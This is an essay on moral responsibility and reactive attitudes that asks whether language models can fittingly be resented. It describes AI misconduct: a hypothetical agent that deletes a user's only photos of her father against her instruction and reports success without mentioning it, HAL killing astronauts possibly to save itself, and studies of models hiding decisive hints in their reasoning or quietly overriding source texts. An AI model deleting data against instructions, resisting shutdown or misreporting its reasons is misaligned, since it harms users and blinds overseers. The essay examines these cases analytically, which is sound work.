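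The bird passes this test, since it has had no chance to train the fox. Its trick is instinctive, and the bird performs it even when it has better reasons to stay on the nest. Dennett still considered the bird as much a second-order system "as any man", because we can explain its behavior by a wish to deceive, whether or not anything in its head represents that wish. Yet nobody thinks the bird has wronged the fox, so having attitudes about other minds, in this thin sense, doesn't make an animal accountable.

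Dennett found part of the answer in the work of the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. Suppose a man parks across a gateway and traps an ambulance behind it. If he didn't know about the ambulance, he can tell us why he parked there but not why he trapped it. Dennett took from Anscombe the view that we can hold people responsible for an action under a given description only if they were aware of it under that description, because only then can they tell us their reasons. If people can exchange reasons with us, we can also argue them out of what they are doing. Dennett concluded that if someone is incapable of "listening to reason" in some matter, we cannot hold him responsible for it.

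People also blame each other for oversights. A sister might blame her brother for forgetting her operation. In a footnote on such cases, Dennett traces the blame to something the person knowingly did or failed to do. On this account, the brother might be to blame for deciding not to write down the date. But he may never have made such a decision, and his sister could still resent him for not caring enough to remember.

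The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed second-order volitions as another mark of persons. A smoker has one if she wants her desire to quit, rather than her desire for a cigarette, to determine what she does. Frankfurt called anyone who has desires but no such volitions a "wanton", a category in which he included all nonhuman animals and small children. Dennett agreed, and argued that the difference matters because the smoker has to treat herself as she would treat another person to change her own desires. She has to offer herself arguments, threats and bribes, which requires the same ability to give and respond to reasons that she uses with other people.

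Frankfurt's condition is still too weak to explain accountability. Watson (1982) pointed out in *Free Will* that Frankfurt did not restrict what second-order volitions are about, so people who have them need not share any basis for a serious conversation with others. A swindler who wants to control his temper because it frightens off customers has a second-order volition, but he may not care at all what he does to them.

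Dennett thought the six conditions describe an ideal that human beings only approach, and that any "passing grade" would be arbitrary. He did not claim that meeting all six is enough to make something a person. Some cases can still be clear, just as a baby is clearly not ready to vote even though a voting age of eighteen is somewhat arbitrary.

Dennett also wrote that if a man did wrong knowingly and of his own free will, that is itself a reason to doubt that he is a person. The idea comes from his reading of John Rawls, who derived principles of justice by asking what rules a group of rational, self-interested people would agree to live by. Dennett thought this was like working out the most rational move for a chess computer. On this reading, someone who acts unjustly falls short of the rationality we assume when we treat him as a person, just as a computer does when it makes a bad move.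 But a chess player who sees her opponent blunder lowers her estimate of his skill and goes on playing. A theft might similarly lower our estimate of how reasonable the thief is, without suggesting that he can't listen to reason.

### HAL and Superman

In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, first published in the 1990s, Dennett (2020) applied these ideas to HAL, the computer that kills four astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Murder requires what lawyers call a guilty mind, which need not involve any emotion. Dennett thought even Spock, the unemotional officer in *Star Trek*, could meet this requirement, because he has purposes and beliefs.

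In 1996, the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a game. Dennett credited the win to Deep Blue rather than its programmers, but he did not think it could deserve blame, because it could only play chess and could not even consider cheating. A human grandmaster might be to blame for winning a game that he should have thrown to save someone's life. To be open to such blame, a machine would have to know about life beyond chess. It would also need higher-order intentionality, meaning beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires, which Dennett called "a necessary precondition for moral responsibility". Deep Blue never searched the same line of play twice, but only because its designers had built it that way. It could not notice a bad habit in its own play and try to correct it, so nobody could teach it by pointing one out.

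HAL seems to have this ability. It reports that it can't rid itself of a suspicion about the mission. When it assures an astronaut of its enthusiasm, it may be sincere or only trying to save itself, and Dennett thought that anything able to mean such a statement must also be able not to mean it. He suggested that HAL's lawyer could argue that HAL had gone mad under the strain, that its training amounted to brainwashing and left it unable to be "moved by reasons", or that it killed under duress because it didn't understand that the astronauts could switch it back on. Dennett regarded the death of a Japanese repairman crushed by a factory robot arm in 1981 as an ordinary industrial accident, and nobody would offer such a defence for the arm.

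Dennett (2019), in *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, adapted from his chapter in *Possible Minds*, added a different kind of requirement. He had once challenged his students to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf. He argued that robots, like Superman, are too invulnerable to make a credible promise. A robot would hardly mind prison, and dismantling it would not kill it if somebody kept a copy of its software. He suggested that people would be reckless too if they could back themselves up every week, since someone could dive off a high bridge on Saturday and be back on Sunday with no memory of it.

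This argument gives a stranger a good reason not to lend money to a robot. But it is about penalties, and people have other reasons for keeping their promises. Other characters trust Superman's word because he is honest, not because they could punish him for breaking it. Resentment doesn't require a penalty either. If a dying man breaks a promise to his daughter, she can resent him even though she has no way to punish him. Invulnerability would matter more if it meant that a robot could not mind what anyone thought of it, but a physically invulnerable being like Superman can still be hurt by a friend's reproach.

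### Blame as a message

Strawson listed the kinds of people we exempt from resentment, but Watson complained in 1987 that Strawson had not explained why they are exempt. Beglin recounts Watson's own explanation in *Two Strawsonian Strategies for Accounting for Morally Responsible Agency*. Resentment and indignation are "forms of communication" that express a demand for reasonable regard, and it makes no sense to address a demand to someone who cannot understand it.

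Macnamara argues in *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency* that only someone who can appreciate moral reasons is a responsible agent. A responsible agent must be able to take the role of the person blamed. Blame is addressed to that person in particular, just as a mother's demand that her children clean their rooms is addressed to the children. If their grandmother overhears and cleans the rooms herself, the mother has not got what she asked for. The proper recipient of a message must be able to respond as it requires. Blame requires a sincere admission of fault, which typically means feeling guilty and making amends, and only someone who can appreciate moral reasons can do that.

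The philosopher T. M. Scanlon objected to the idea that resentment communicates something, because people often keep their resentment to themselves. Macnamara replied that a message is different from the act of sending it. A "No Trespassing" sign, for example, is already a message while it is still in the owner's garage.

This may show that unexpressed resentment can be a message, but it doesn't answer another part of Scanlon's objection. He allowed that expressing blame may be pointless if the other person can't appreciate it, but he denied that this makes the blame itself inappropriate. A victim might be right about how someone has treated her even if he will never understand her complaint, just as someone who can't read a "no trespassing" sign can still be trespassing. To show that her resentment would nevertheless be inappropriate, a defender of Watson has to show that resentment implies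 more about its target than that he treated her badly.

Smith, in *Gary Watson*, doubts that holding people responsible always involves addressing them. He imagines you run a coffee shop and a competitor opens one next door, stocks too little coffee and is rude to his customers. When he goes out of business, you hold him responsible, although you never wanted to urge him to do better and may have hoped he would fail. But you don't resent him for ruining his own shop, so the example leaves open whether resentment is a form of address. Watson thought people can make moral demands without wanting the offender to suffer. He had in mind Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who confronted their oppressors with little or no malice.

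### Fairness and the power to act on reasons

R. Jay Wallace reached a similar conclusion by asking when it is fair to blame someone. He proposed starting from "the stance of the moral judge" (quoted in First Things' *Feeling Good*) and then using principles of fairness to work out who can properly be judged. Wallace connects resentment with a readiness to impose sanctions, so he thinks it is unfair to resent people who cannot grasp moral reasons and control their behaviour accordingly.

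Wallace's condition can exempt someone whom Watson's would not. A woman with a compulsion to steal may understand exactly why shopkeepers object and feel guilty every time. Watson would not exempt her, because she understands the message, but if she cannot stop, Wallace would say it is unfair to blame her.

It is hard to tell a person who cannot resist a temptation from one who can but does not, because both give in. In his early work, Watson doubted that there is any difference, because if a man knows he should resist and is able to, it is unclear why he would give in, unless he could not resist after all. Smith answers that the man was able to resist if he would have done so in situations much like the actual one, using habits of attention and imagination he already has. For instance, he might have resisted if he had pictured his wife's face. If he was unable to resist, he could have succeeded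 only in very different circumstances.

David Shoemaker divides responsibility into three kinds and ties each to a pair of feelings. Suppose a colleague lets you take the blame for his mistake.

| Kind of responsibility | What it concerns | Feelings | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Character | Disdain and admiration | You despise him as a coward |
| Answerability | Judgment about reasons | Regret and pride | He comes to regret a decision that he can explain but not defend |
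| Accountability | Regard for others | Anger and gratitude | You are angry that he cared so little about what happened to you |

An agent may be responsible in one of these ways and not in another, because each requires different abilities. An action is attributable to someone only if it expresses what he lastingly cares about. He is answerable only if he can weigh reasons for doing one thing rather than another, and accountable only if he can also give weight to other people's interests and feelings. Under Shoemaker's division, someone can therefore deserve contempt without being a fit target of resentment.

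Beglin warns against assuming that every reactive attitude requires the same abilities. A polite rejection can hurt someone's feelings even though it involves no disregard for her. Wallace takes resentment to be a response to the breach of a moral obligation, while anger may be a response to the breach of any norm. So the farmer's fury at the fox is hardly evidence that he resents it.

### Dogs and four-year-olds

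An owner may shout at her dog for stealing a roast, but if a squirt of water would keep the dog off the table just as well, she loses nothing by using it without explaining herself. All the theories exempt the dog because it lacks nearly everything they require. It can't discuss its reasons, understand a moral demand or govern itself by one. Animals therefore do little to help us choose between the theories.

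Children are a more useful case because they acquire these abilities at different times. A four-year-old who hits her brother can explain that he took her truck, and she may well understand that she hurt him, but she may have little idea of what it means to promise to share it next week. Dennett's phrase "in some matter" fits her because she can listen to reason about hitting before she can do so about promises. Watson similarly wrote, in a passage Beglin quotes, that reactive attitudes are not "(as fully)" appropriate toward those who don't fully grasp the demand. On this view, resentment of a child can be partly fitting, and becomes more fitting as she grows.

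She may also understand a rule before she can keep to it. When she is tired, she may know that she mustn't hit and do it anyway. She would therefore become a fit target of blame sooner under Watson's condition about understanding the demand than under Wallace's condition about control. Parents seem to recognise both conditions, since they often take a tired child's outbursts less seriously even when she knows the rule.

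### Can a psychopath be cruel?

Psychopaths are the hardest case because they can plan, talk and give reasons as well as anyone. Philosophers in this debate use the word for a somewhat idealised figure. *Psychopaths and Symmetry* (Talbert 2021) adopts Dana Nelkin's description of someone who is generally rational but "constitutionally incapable of seeing other people's pain as a reason" not to hurt them. But clinicians measure psychopathy on a scale that also covers traits such as charm, impulsiveness and habitual lying.

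Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, offers evidence that some real people come close to Nelkin's description. He and his collaborators gave prisoners a rapid task designed to show whether words for moral wrongs, such as "murder", automatically produced a negative response. They used this task instead of relying on what prisoners said about right and wrong because psychopaths lie easily. The response was much weaker or absent in prisoners who scored high for psychopathy than in those who scored low, although the high scorers responded normally to unpleasant things unrelated to morality. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths can recite moral rules without appreciating them. He holds that their crimes are attributable to them but that they are not accountable, and he would confine them securely, under a verdict like insanity, instead of punishing them.

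The experiment does not quite establish this. Sinnott-Armstrong modelled it on research into implicit bias, which finds that many people who endorse racial equality have automatic responses that conflict with it. If someone can sincerely believe in equality despite them, a prisoner might sincerely believe that murder is wrong without having the usual automatic response to the word.

Suppose, though, that some people do fit Nelkin's description. Talbert sets out three views of them. Watson thinks that psychopaths can be cruel but are not accountable, because they cannot take part in mutual recognition. Nelkin thinks that psychopaths are not accountable and cannot even be cruel. Talbert, along with Scanlon and Angela Smith, thinks that psychopaths can be cruel and that their victims can fittingly resent them for it.

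Talbert bases his case on the judgments that psychopaths, like other wrongdoers, make about their victims. A psychopath who robs a shop for beer money can see that he is hurting the shopkeeper, and he judges that her pain is no reason to stop. He cannot think of this in moral terms, but Talbert argues that his judgment still has a moral meaning for her, because he dismisses something she rightly considers important.

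Watson's imaginary creature Psychlops is a problem for this argument. Psychlops can judge that a flavour is a reason to eat something, and hardly anything else. If it ate you, its behaviour would imply that your death didn't matter, but Watson calls it "too simple a creature to be malicious, as distinct from ferocious". Talbert replies that a psychopath judges a far wider range of reasons, lives among other people and can oppose their aims simply because those aims are theirs. So even on the most permissive of the three views, a fit target of resentment has to be a broadly rational agent that can weigh our interests and dismiss them, which rules out a fox.

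Nelkin argues that dismissing someone's pain is not enough to make a person a fit target of resentment. She imagines a psychopath who enjoys watching other people have a good time. He might give them plenty of pleasure, but she would not call him kind, because he does nothing for their sake. By the same reasoning, cruelty should take more than enjoying people's pain. Talbert answers that something very like gratitude toward this psychopath could still be appropriate. If a stranger helps us and says it was his pleasure, we don't take back our thanks on learning that it really was.

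Talbert also asks why an ability that someone does not use should matter so much. Two people might each injure you to get what they want, without considering whether it is wrong. One is a psychopath, and the other could have seen that it was wrong. Nelkin says that the worst kind of indifference is possible only for someone who "is aware of something and still does not care". But neither of these people was aware of doing wrong. Talbert points out that if resentment requires actual awareness, many ordinary, thoughtless wrongdoers are not fit targets of it either.

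Wallace's concern with fairness suggests an answer. On Smith's account of powers, if the situation had been slightly different, the ordinary wrongdoer would have seen that he was wronging you, so it is fair to expect him to have seen it, but it would not be fair to expect this of the psychopath. That gives us a reason to treat them differently, although it does not show that either had more ill will when he hurt you.

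How much this difference matters depends on what thought resentment involves. Talbert suggests the thought may simply be that someone intentionally and without justification treated me in a way I did not deserve, which can be true of a psychopath. But it may also include the thought that he could have recognised why he should not treat me like that, which would be false of a psychopath. Talbert adds that even then, a very similar emotion without this second thought would still fit the psychopath. The disagreement is therefore partly about which emotion should be called resentment.

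### Hating a man you cannot argue with

Watson described a feeling that seems to support Talbert. In a footnote to his introduction to *Free Will*, he recalled watching a television documentary about an American Nazi. He loathed the man and "would gladly see him dead", although he did not regard him as a potential moral interlocutor. He found the Nazi "all the more detestable for that", and thought such attitudes were appropriate here if anywhere.

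Watson was drawn both to the idea that responsible people must be able to respond to moral criticism and to the idea that evil people deserve blame more than anyone. He saw that these ideas conflict if the worst people are the least able to respond. *The limits of evil and the role of moral address* (1998) reports that Watson later raised this as a problem for Strawson's theory. Once we add that blame is a form of moral address, the theory seems to imply that being extremely evil excuses a person from blame.

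The footnote does not show that resentment can fit someone who is unable to understand it, partly because Watson felt loathing rather than resentment. Resentment involves a demand, and a person who makes a demand wants the other to meet it, or at least to admit that he should have. Someone who only wants a man dead may be making no such demand. In Shoemaker's terms, Watson's feeling may be closer to disdain for the man's character than to anger at his disregard for others, and we can disdain someone's character without expecting him to answer for it.

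The Nazi may also have been refusing to listen to moral criticism rather than unable to respond to it. A man who would rush his own injured child to hospital can see another person's pain as a reason to act. If he ignores the pain of Jewish children, he is withholding a regard that he is able to give, which makes him a better target for resentment. Dennett made a similar point about HAL when he required a moral agent to have only a modicum of empathy. He wrote that we certainly don't excuse male chauvinists for failing to see women as people.

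If the man really had no such ability, his victims could still hate him and say they didn't deserve what he did to them. They might also stop waiting for him to be sorry, as people sometimes do with a violent relative who has dementia.

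## Do language models meet those conditions?

Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to sort her family photographs and tells it not to delete any. It finds two folders that look alike, deletes one, which held the only pictures of her late father, and reports that the job is done. When she complains, the agent apologises, explains that it took the folder for a duplicate and promises to take more care. If a human assistant had done this, she might fittingly resent his carelessness about something he knew was precious to her. Whether she can fittingly resent the agent depends on which of the human assistant's abilities it shares, and researchers have recently tested several of them.

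### Can a model tell what someone else believes?

The woman thought her photographs were safe. A human assistant would have known that she thought so and that she was relying on him. Psychologists test for this kind of understanding with false-belief tasks. In one, a character finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". A child who understands that beliefs can be wrong will say that the character expects chocolate.

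Models do fairly well on such tasks, according to a review in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). For a 2024 study, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, so no model could have memorised them from its training data. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. When an earlier researcher made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would be mistaken. Both models are now several generations old, so this failure is more useful for designing tests than for judging current systems.

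*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) examines how two open models of moderate size arrive at the right answer internally. One group of attention heads, which are components that pass information between words, tracks whether a representation still matches the world. A second group, later in the network, retrieves the answer. The first group's work is not specific to minds, since a photograph can also be out of date. The paper leaves open whether the models also have mechanisms specific to beliefs. Whether they do hardly matters for predicting where a character will look, but it could matter for a complaint, because a person, unlike a photograph, can feel let down when she discovers that she was wrong.

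A bird that lures a fox away from its nest meets the weakest version of this condition, so a model that passes these tests meets only a small part of what accountability requires.

### Can it understand a moral complaint?

The woman's complaint has several parts. She gave a clear instruction, the pictures were irreplaceable, the agent could have checked with her, and it reported success without mentioning that it had deleted anything. A model that understood her would pick out these parts without being told.

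Researchers have tested this ability by scoring models' discussions of moral cases against human-written rubrics, and even the best models scored surprisingly low. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) attributes much of the shortfall to the test. The open-ended questions did not draw out everything the models could have said, and the rubrics left out some reasonable points. When leading models wrote rubrics themselves, they included 83–89% of the considerations in the human-written ones.

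A model might know which considerations people usually raise without being guided by them. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes moral performance, giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, giving them for morally appropriate reasons. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) collects mixed findings from earlier work. People rate models' moral justifications at least as highly as those of professional ethicists. Yet models' verdicts on particular cases can conflict with the principles they endorse, and their justifications can change to suit the user's apparent identity.

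That last habit is moral sycophancy. One test is to ask whether the agent would have apologised in the same words if the woman had deleted the folder herself and then accused it. If so, its apology is no evidence that it understood what was wrong. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a more general test, which compares a model's answers to two prompts that differ only in ways that should not matter morally. A morally sensitive model should name much the same moral features both times. The method avoids having models "mark each other's homework" because it compares the answers directly instead of using a second model as a judge.

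A model that fails such a test probably doesn't understand the complaint very well. One that passes may still resemble the idealised psychopath, who can say exactly why his victim objects but gives her objection no weight. Freire and colleagues conclude that current models lack moral competence if we reserve the term for agents capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Their conclusion leaves open whether understanding a complaint requires all of those capacities. Watson's condition is less demanding than Macnamara's, which requires a sincere admission of fault.

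### Will it do better next time?

McGeer thought that a competent moral agent must be disposed to learn from correction. Within one conversation, a model can do something like this. The woman's complaint remains in its input, so if she then asks it to sort her letters, it will probably check before deleting any. But the complaint has not changed the model's parameters, so if she opens a new conversation the next day, the agent will have no record of what happened unless its software has saved a note.

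A note can be an adequate substitute for learning. If a forgetful human assistant wrote himself a reminder about a complaint, nobody would say that he had ignored it. What an agent writes and how it applies the note matter more than its need for one. Suppose it responds to a user's complaint by writing "Never delete this user's files without asking". If it then overwrites an old letter of hers with a new draft, because overwriting isn't deleting, it has followed the note without understanding why she was upset. Asking her first would show that it could apply her complaint to a case she hadn't mentioned.

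The developer might also use complaints like hers to retrain the model, which could make it more careful with everyone. Retraining would improve its conduct more reliably than any note. But McGeer had in mind someone who corrects himself because he sees the point of the criticism, and here it would be the developer who saw the point and corrected the model.

### Are the reasons it gives its real reasons?

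Dennett held that responsible people can tell us their reasons and that we can argue them out of what they are doing, so it matters a great deal whether a model's stated reasons are the ones that caused its action. The agent told the woman that it thought the folder was a duplicate. If that is true, she can argue with its reasoning, for instance by pointing out that it never compared the files. If the agent made up the explanation afterwards, her argument would not address what led to the deletion.

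Researchers usually test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by planting a hint. Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice question, but answers B when the question comes with a remark that a professor favours B. The remark evidently changed the answer, so an honest account of the model's reasoning would mention it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on models that write out their reasoning before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the models' reasoning was faithful as little as 25% of the time for some kinds of hint, while *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that they disclosed a hint well under 20% of the time. On either figure, the models often left out what had decided their answer. Further training that rewarded correct results made their reasoning more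 faithful, but the improvement soon levelled off.

A model's private reasoning can also differ from its answer to the user. *Lie to Me* (2026) searched both the reasoning and the answer for words that refer to the hint.

| Model | Mentions the hint in its reasoning | Mentions the hint in its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |

No other model in the study acknowledged hints as consistently in both places. The figures are rough, since a model can use a word like "professor" without acknowledging that the hint influenced its answer. Still, if a human adviser's private notes showed that he had relied on a tip that his report left out, the client would suspect him of hiding it. But a model may leave out a hint only because its training favoured short, confident answers.

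Planted hints are rather artificial, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looks for the same problem in more ordinary use. It tests an explanation by changing what the explanation cites and checking whether the model's behaviour changes too. In some cases the written reasoning named the wrong cause, and in others it left out an important part of the decision. The woman could test her agent this way by giving a copy of it two folders that look nothing alike. If the copy still deleted one of them, the agent's explanation about duplicates would be false.

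Models also differ in how they go wrong. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines cases where models override a source text they are supposed to follow. In tests with what the study calls opposing sources, Claude Sonnet's reasoning argued that the text was misinformation and then departed from it in 65.1% of cases overall, and in 96.7% of those on safety and social topics. GPT-4o's reasoning typically discussed how the document was organised and never mentioned the coming departure from the text. DeepSeek-V3 stayed faithful in 81.3% of cases. A user who reads Claude's reasoning can dispute the reason it gives, though she may not realise that the model has set her task aside. GPT-4o's reasoning gives no explanation for her to dispute. The study also found that when a model's reasoning concluded that it should follow the text, the model almost always did, which suggests that the written reasoning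 and the behaviour are connected.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, use such evidence to advise against accepting, without further checks, a model's written reasoning as a sufficient explanation of what it did. They would still use that reasoning to monitor models and communicate with them.

People also get their own reasons wrong. A manager who rejects an applicant because of his accent may sincerely believe he did so because the applicant lacked experience. This mistake does not exempt the manager from blame, and we may blame him more for it. But we can show him that he hired less experienced people with different accents, and expect him to be troubled by it. So unreliable explanations alone do not exempt a model. A model would be exempt if its explanations had no steady connection with its conduct, because then nothing said about its reasons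 could change what it did. The evidence so far suggests a real but patchy connection.

### Can a model report its own internal states?

If the agent writes "I regret deleting your photographs", it appears to be reporting a state of its own. For such reports to count as more than guesses from public evidence, a model would need what philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains this with the example of hunger. You know that you are hungry without watching yourself walk to the fridge, while other people have to infer it from your face or from what you say.

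Some apparent self-reports are only guesses. When researchers asked models for their temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, the answers followed the style of the text the models had written, which anyone could have read, rather than the actual setting. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more encouraging experiment, in which researchers trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first predicted itself better than the second did, so it seems to have used something not in the records. But when researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical, each model's verdicts matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

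The Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey tried a more direct test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He found the pattern of internal activity for a concept, such as writing in capital letters, added it to a model's activity during an unrelated request, and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. In some trials the model said yes and named the concept. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that in a hundred control trials, with nothing added, the models never claimed to notice anything. It also cautions that models cannot reliably tell a change to their internal activity from a change to the text they are reading, so they may only be detecting that something is odd.

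A model can also detect more than it reports. *Latent Introspection* (2026) repeated the test on an open model with 32 billion parameters. The model's most likely answer was "no" whether or not the researchers had added a concept, but its intermediate layers carried a signal of the added concept, and better prompts made the answers reflect much more of that signal. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies components that affect whether a model reports a change and where in the text it locates the change. On this evidence, before answering, the network processes information about its own state and regulates whether that information is expressed.

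*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sums up the field by saying that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. Detecting an added concept is also much simpler than recognising regret. Nobody has a settled account of what regret would look like inside a model, so nobody can yet check whether the agent's sentence about the photographs reports anything inside the model.

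### Does it care, and has it anything to lose?

When a good human assistant learns that he has destroyed someone's only pictures of her father, he is hurt partly because he cares about her and partly because he has something of his own to lose, such as her good opinion. Strawson's demand for good will affects people largely because they care how others regard them.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) tests whether models report an internal state associated with pain. When the researchers induced such a state, the model's behaviour changed. They could still detect the state in the model's activity at the point where it formed its answer, and they could train the model to name the state without error. But when they just asked, the model reported pain no more often than in matched control conditions, except in one case where the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher. "Pain" here refers to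 a pattern that influences behaviour, and the experiment gives no reason to think that the model feels pain.

Models can also write fluently about pain without any such experiment. They produce coherent life stories full of injury, shame and fear of replacement, and *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) notes that researchers can change the emotional tone of these stories by presenting their relationship to the model differently. So a model may have a state that works a little like pain and not report it, and the reports a user does see may depend mostly on how she asks. If the agent tells the woman that it feels terrible, she should not treat this as strong evidence that it does.

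Concern for others may be easier to detect from conduct. If the agent backed up her pictures without being asked, or admitted a mistake she would never have found, it would be treating her interests as a reason to act. The admission would be better evidence if the agent lost a high rating by making it. This would show what we might call functional concern, a state that affects conduct as caring does, whether or not it feels like anything. Philosophers disagree about whether functional concern is concern at all.

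It is also unclear what would have to last for the agent to answer for what it did. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* warns that the phrase "the AI" may not refer to any one thing. If the woman complains a month later, the conversation will be over and the company may have replaced the model. The new model could read the log and explain the deletion, but a technician could do the same. A man who was too drunk to remember insulting someone also has to rely on what others tell him, but he can still apologise for the insult as his own act because he is plainly the same man. The new model would need a comparable connection to the deletion, and what connection would be enough depends on whether the woman was dealing with a model, a conversation or a character.

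### No character, no judgment and no regard

In *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, Tollon (2022) applied Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility to AI and concluded that the objective stance is right in all three. An AI system has no character to admire or despise, because it doesn't care about anything, and any values it stands for come from the people who designed and deployed it. It has no judgment to be proud of or regret, because a program that advises a doctor can give only a technical explanation of its result, while a justification would have to appeal to standards outside the system. It cannot show poor regard for others, because it cannot weigh their interests.

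Tollon wrote a few months before the release of ChatGPT, and his argument about judgment is now the most dated part of his case. Current models produce plenty of justifications. If the woman asks why it was wrong to delete her pictures, the agent can cite her instruction, their value to her and its failure to check. It can't reliably give her the technical explanation that Tollon thought was the most a machine could offer. He could reply that these justifications don't express any judgment of the model's own, and the evidence about unfaithful reasoning gives him some support. But that claim now has to be tested on particular models, and he could no longer support it by saying that machines offer only technical explanations.

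His argument about regard has a similar weakness. The rubric results show that models can identify whose interests an action affects, but his argument also requires that nothing in a model gives those interests any weight when it acts. An agent that regularly gave up a higher score to protect its users' interests would be strong evidence against him.

Tollon also discusses a lesser kind of answerability, which the philosopher Daniel Tigard proposed for machines. If a viewer asks why a streaming service recommended a show, the service might answer that it was because of what she watched last week. This answer may satisfy her without making the service morally responsible. Tollon worries that companies could use satisfying answers to gloss over ethical problems in their designs. An agent's apology might have the same effect if it calmed the woman down and she never asked the company why its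 product deletes files without confirmation.

### What a complaint is for

A passenger whose train was cancelled complains to the railway's chatbot, which apologises and gives her the same refund a sympathetic clerk would have given. In *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) argue that she still lacks the sincere acknowledgement she also wanted, that the railway treated her badly. A bored clerk who recites company policy also fails to give her this, but he could have taken her complaint seriously, which they say a chatbot cannot do.

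Following Darwall, they think that addressing a moral demand to someone means recognising that person's authority to make demands in return. They therefore conclude that a user lowers herself if she treats a chatbot as her equal when it cannot recognise her standing. They compare this to the case of Incitatus, the horse that the emperor Caligula supposedly wanted to make a consul. Senators who had to heed the horse's advice would be humiliated, because they would be granting it authority over them while having none over it.

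Van der Rijt and colleagues object to only some uses of chatbots. Asking a chatbot for the weather in Oslo doesn't presuppose that it has moral abilities, just as using a cash machine doesn't. They are more troubled when a user asks a chatbot to rearrange her week so that she gets more work done without neglecting her family, because this requires judging what counts as neglect.

Their argument depends on the claim that chatbots cannot respond to moral reasons. They support it by explaining how language models predict the next word and noting that most researchers deny that current models have beliefs, emotions or consciousness. But explaining how a network computes doesn't by itself show which abilities it has acquired. Language models can list five-sixths of the moral considerations in a difficult case, which Caligula's horse Incitatus could not do. The better evidence for their view is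 that models adapt their moral justifications to suit the user, since agreeing with a complaint doesn't really acknowledge it if the model would have agreed with any complaint.

### Is sampling a kind of choosing?

The argument in Keshet's *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) applies to every system built like today's language models, however well it performs.

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to something is morally responsible.
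2. An agent can commit itself only if its thoughts have meaning for the agent itself, and only if it can regard its actions as its own.
3. Language models meet neither condition.
4. So language models are not morally responsible.

To explain the second premise, Keshet contrasts a person who thinks there is a dog in the yard with a thermometer that reads 22°C. The person is mistaken if there is no dog, but a thermometer with the wrong reading is only malfunctioning, because the reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. He calls the person's kind of meaning intrinsic and the thermometer's derived, and he thinks language models have only the derived kind. Dennett would have rejected the contrast, since he thought that human thoughts also owe their meaning to a design process, natural selection.

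The title refers to how a model picks its next word. The network gives every candidate word a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one at random:

P(word i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of word i and T is the temperature. Suppose an agent's next word will be either "delete", with a score of 2, or "keep", with a score of 1. It will pick "delete" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5, and the probability approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. Keshet argues that randomness doesn't make an action anyone's own, though the variation it produces might look like choice among alternatives.

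He is right about that, but the point has less force against models than his title suggests. Randomness doesn't rule out choice either. A man who flips a coin to pick between two cafés has still chosen to go out for coffee. Developers can also turn the randomness off, which would leave open the question of whether the model chooses anything. And an action such as deleting a folder may follow from hundreds of words of reasoning. If the agent deletes the folder in nearly every run, even though sampling varies its wording, then something more stable than sampling explains the deletion.

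The argument therefore depends on the third premise. Keshet says that developers train models to continue human text, without letting them generate anything or correct themselves, and that the result is a grasp of statistical patterns rather than of reasons. This is a fair description of pre-training, but in post-training by reinforcement learning, a model generates its own attempts and the developer adjusts it according to how well they turn out. Keshet also considers the compatibilist reply that an action is free if it comes from a process that responds to reasons. He accepts that standard but denies that models meet it, because their behaviour follows statistical correlations. But a process could follow statistical correlations and also respond to reasons. To test whether a model does, we would have to change the reasons in a situation and see whether its behaviour changes as it should.

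His best evidence is that a model may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another defend breaking them, with no ability to reconcile the two. Plenty of people are inconsistent about promises, but a friend can confront them with what they said last week, and they have to retract one statement or explain the difference. A model can also retract or explain if both statements are in front of it, but in the second conversation it normally has no access to what it said in the first.

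### Does accountability require consciousness?

Many people would give a simpler reason why the agent can't be a fit target of resentment, which is that it can't feel anything. Semler (2025) argues in *On Artificial Moral Agency* that this reason is not enough. She asks us to imagine TJ, an extraterrestrial who speaks English, deals with people and has an anatomy that scientists do not understand. To decide whether TJ is a moral agent, we would need to know which abilities moral agency requires. MINT Lab's *Moral Agency Without Consciousness* lists the four in Semler's account: action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding. She argues that a system could have all four without being conscious.

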